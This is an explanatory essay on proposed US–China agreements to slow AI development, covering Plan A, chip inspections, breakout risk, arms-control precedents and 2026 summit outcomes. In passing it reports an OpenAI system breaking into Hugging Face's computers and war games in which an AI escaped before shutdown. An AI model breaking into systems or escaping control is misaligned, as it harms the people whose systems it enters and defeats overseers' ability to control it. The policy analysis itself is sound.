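The ban on research is the weakest part. Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But AI agents now do much of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so counting skilled people no longer shows who could do it. According to the draft, once AI can automate a substantial part of AI development, governments must control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. That would require much more intrusive inspections than the draft describes.

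### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not forecast, a slowdown it calls Plan A. AI would keep improving, but slowly, and a deal between America and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries advance together.

Plan A limits AI's capability instead of computation. Both governments would raise a shared ceiling together, then hold it for some years from the mid-2030s, when AI would be about as good as the best human experts. Those systems would work on alignment inside guarded data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the plan, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace existing chips and move nearly all of them to sites that both could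 audit. Companies would publish their training methods but could keep model weights and customer conversations private.

Each country would regulate its own companies while the other watched. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explains that if the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing. Chips might stop working unless they received a regular code from the rival country. Or America could put its new data centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the other's home territory. This resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that both sides would agree in advance to be vulnerable. Without this vulnerability, a broken deal would start a faster race than before, because both countries would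 have more chips.

The plan's creators think something like it has a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Critics think the politics is less developed than the engineering. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would watch each other's computers but has no procedure for making decisions. The two governments might disagree, for example, about whether a new model was safe enough to raise the ceiling. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that an American president couldn't simply order all this, because private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and treaties need the Senate's consent.

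Kokotajlo agrees with a different criticism from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the plan assumes America can't regulate AI until China does the same. Kokotajlo would now have America regulate its own companies before approaching China. He suggests limiting them to using 20% of their computing power for research and training, with the rest going to customers. He guesses that they now use about half for research and training, and that the rule might slow progress by 25% to 50%.

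Lifland would accept either Plan A or the MIRI treaty. If China refuses both, he would have America resume development as slowly as it can without losing. That would allow little caution if Chinese companies kept going at full speed, because America's lead is only four to eight months. It would allow more if those companies depend heavily on copying American work. Kokotajlo believes they do, and he thinks slowing American AI may be the most effective way to slow Chinese AI.

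### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that nobody has a large hidden one.

Governments could start counting chips with methods they already have. Inspectors at chip factories could record every new chip. To find older ones, governments could use sales records, satellite photographs, electricity use and tips from employees. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a search would find 98.5% of existing chips.

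Smuggling makes chips harder to count. Kokotajlo worries that China may not know where its smuggled chips are, so it couldn't prove that it was obeying an agreement even if it wanted to. He thinks America should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

Checking what the chips are doing is more difficult. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups. An inspector could therefore limit the connections between groups, which would let a company serve customers but make a large training run very slow. To check a permitted training run, an inspector could take two copies of the model saved at different stages and repeat some of the calculations between them, using the declared data and code. The results should match if the declaration was accurate.

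No company wants a foreign inspector to see its weights, so these checks need equipment that can confirm the result without revealing the model. That equipment isn't ready. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes devices that operators could add to existing data centres, but he calls the design a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. The AI Futures Project thinks suitable equipment could be ready in one or two years and would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the buildings, which is possible now if governments allow it.

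Some kinds of AI would remain hard to inspect. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because few armies would let a rival examine theirs.

### The breakout objection

Aschenbrenner argued that no treaty could last because one side could secretly restart its programme and win before the other reacted. Kokotajlo answers that a secret project would have too few chips. Even if it could reach superintelligence in two years, the declared projects could get there in months because they would have vastly more computing power. A country that found the secret project in time could restart its own work and overtake it.

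A simple example shows how good the inspectors would have to be. Suppose that a country using all its chips could finish the remaining research in one year, and that research speed is proportional to the square root of the number of chips. A project using a fraction s of those chips would then take 1/√s years.

| Share of chips that inspectors miss | Time the secret project needs |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | About 8 years |
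| 10% | About 3 years |
| 25% | 2 years |

The AI Futures Project's own, more detailed calculation gives more than ten years for the 1.5% case. On these figures, a few months of cheating would not be nearly enough, even if inspectors missed a quarter of the chips.

The danger is a discovery that makes chips far less important. In the example, a method that let each chip do the work of 16 would cut the eight years to two. Plan A adds to this danger by making companies publish their research, which a secret project could read. The MIRI treaty is meant to stop the research instead, which requires policing it. Neither can remove the danger, so an agreement of this kind becomes less reliable every year it lasts.

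A government could also expel the inspectors and race openly in its declared data centres. It might then need only months. But its rival would know immediately and would have data centres too, so the race would resume. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI. They say a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

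Aschenbrenner's objection is strongest against a treaty that stops both countries just short of superintelligence, because a cheater would have little work left to do. If they stopped earlier, they would have more time to catch cheating. His objection also leaves out that without a treaty, the rival could use all of its chips for the race and wouldn't need to hide them.

### Missiles, germs and battleships

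Nuclear arms control worked best when each side could count the other's weapons. Each could see the other's missile silos by satellite, and the START treaty of 1991 added inspections on the ground. Its successor, New START, limited America and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 because of bad relations rather than a secret arsenal.

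The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed breakout directly by limiting uranium enrichment. The limits kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which would have given other countries time to respond. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits when the United States left the deal in 2018. An AI agreement with perfect inspections could fail in the same way if a newly elected government withdrew.

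The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992. Secrecy was possible partly because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Dangerous AI is easier to find as long as it needs a huge data centre, but better algorithms reduce the computing power it needs and so make it easier to hide.

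In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. Battleships were expensive, slow to build and hard to hide, and the governments wanted to save money. The treaty held for about 14 years, but navies put their effort into cruisers, which it limited in size but not in number. Japan had accepted three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage, but its navy came to resent the ratio, and Japan left at the end of 1936. Limits on training AI could similarly push countries to compete in whatever the limits left out, such as military robots.

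### Where the talks stand

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they created no way to check that either country complies.

The next step came in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington and the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American and Chinese announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence". *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Xi, who said that AI must develop under human control, with Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

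The incident channel would be useful even if both countries kept racing. If an American system broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. A quick warning could prevent that mistake, though not the accident itself.

Before the leaders met again, Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve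 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. If Harack is right about weapons, this is also one of the hardest promises to verify. A limit on large training runs would be much easier to check, but the two leaders have not announced one.

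Governments may become willing to do more after a serious accident. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, and in a minority of them the players representing America and China agreed to shut down their data centres. 80,000 Hours quotes Kokotajlo as saying that they usually did so too late, after an AI had escaped.

### Does a lead help the leader bargain?

Defenders of racing can argue that China will accept limits only if it expects to lose. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that time is on their side, and that they would want a deal more if they thought America's advantage in chips would keep it ahead. A leader also has something to offer in a deal. Under Plan A, America would publish its algorithms, giving up its lead in them, but keep its advantage in chips.

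The Washington naval conference is a good precedent for rivals agreeing to slow down. In 1921 the United States could have outbuilt every other navy, so its rivals had much to gain from American restraint. Its secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, made the offer believable by opening the conference with a proposal to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, including some still under construction.

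But a country that is ahead has less reason to stop, and Kokotajlo guesses that America is less likely than China to want a deal. The country behind may also suspect, as Japan's navy did, that the leader only wants to keep it there. An offer made after victory, as Aschenbrenner proposes, would be the hardest to believe, because by then nobody could make America keep its word. Amodei's third step, seeking agreements with China while keeping chip controls, raises a similar suspicion. Washington tightened those controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. The meeting still produced an agreement, but it required neither country to give up much.

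A short lead could also run out before the talks finished. The Washington conference took 12 weeks, New START about a year and the first START treaty nine years. If America had a lead of four to eight months and paused while it negotiated, as Lifland recommends, it would still be ahead after talks as short as Washington's. If the talks took as long as New START's, it would stay ahead only if China slowed down too.
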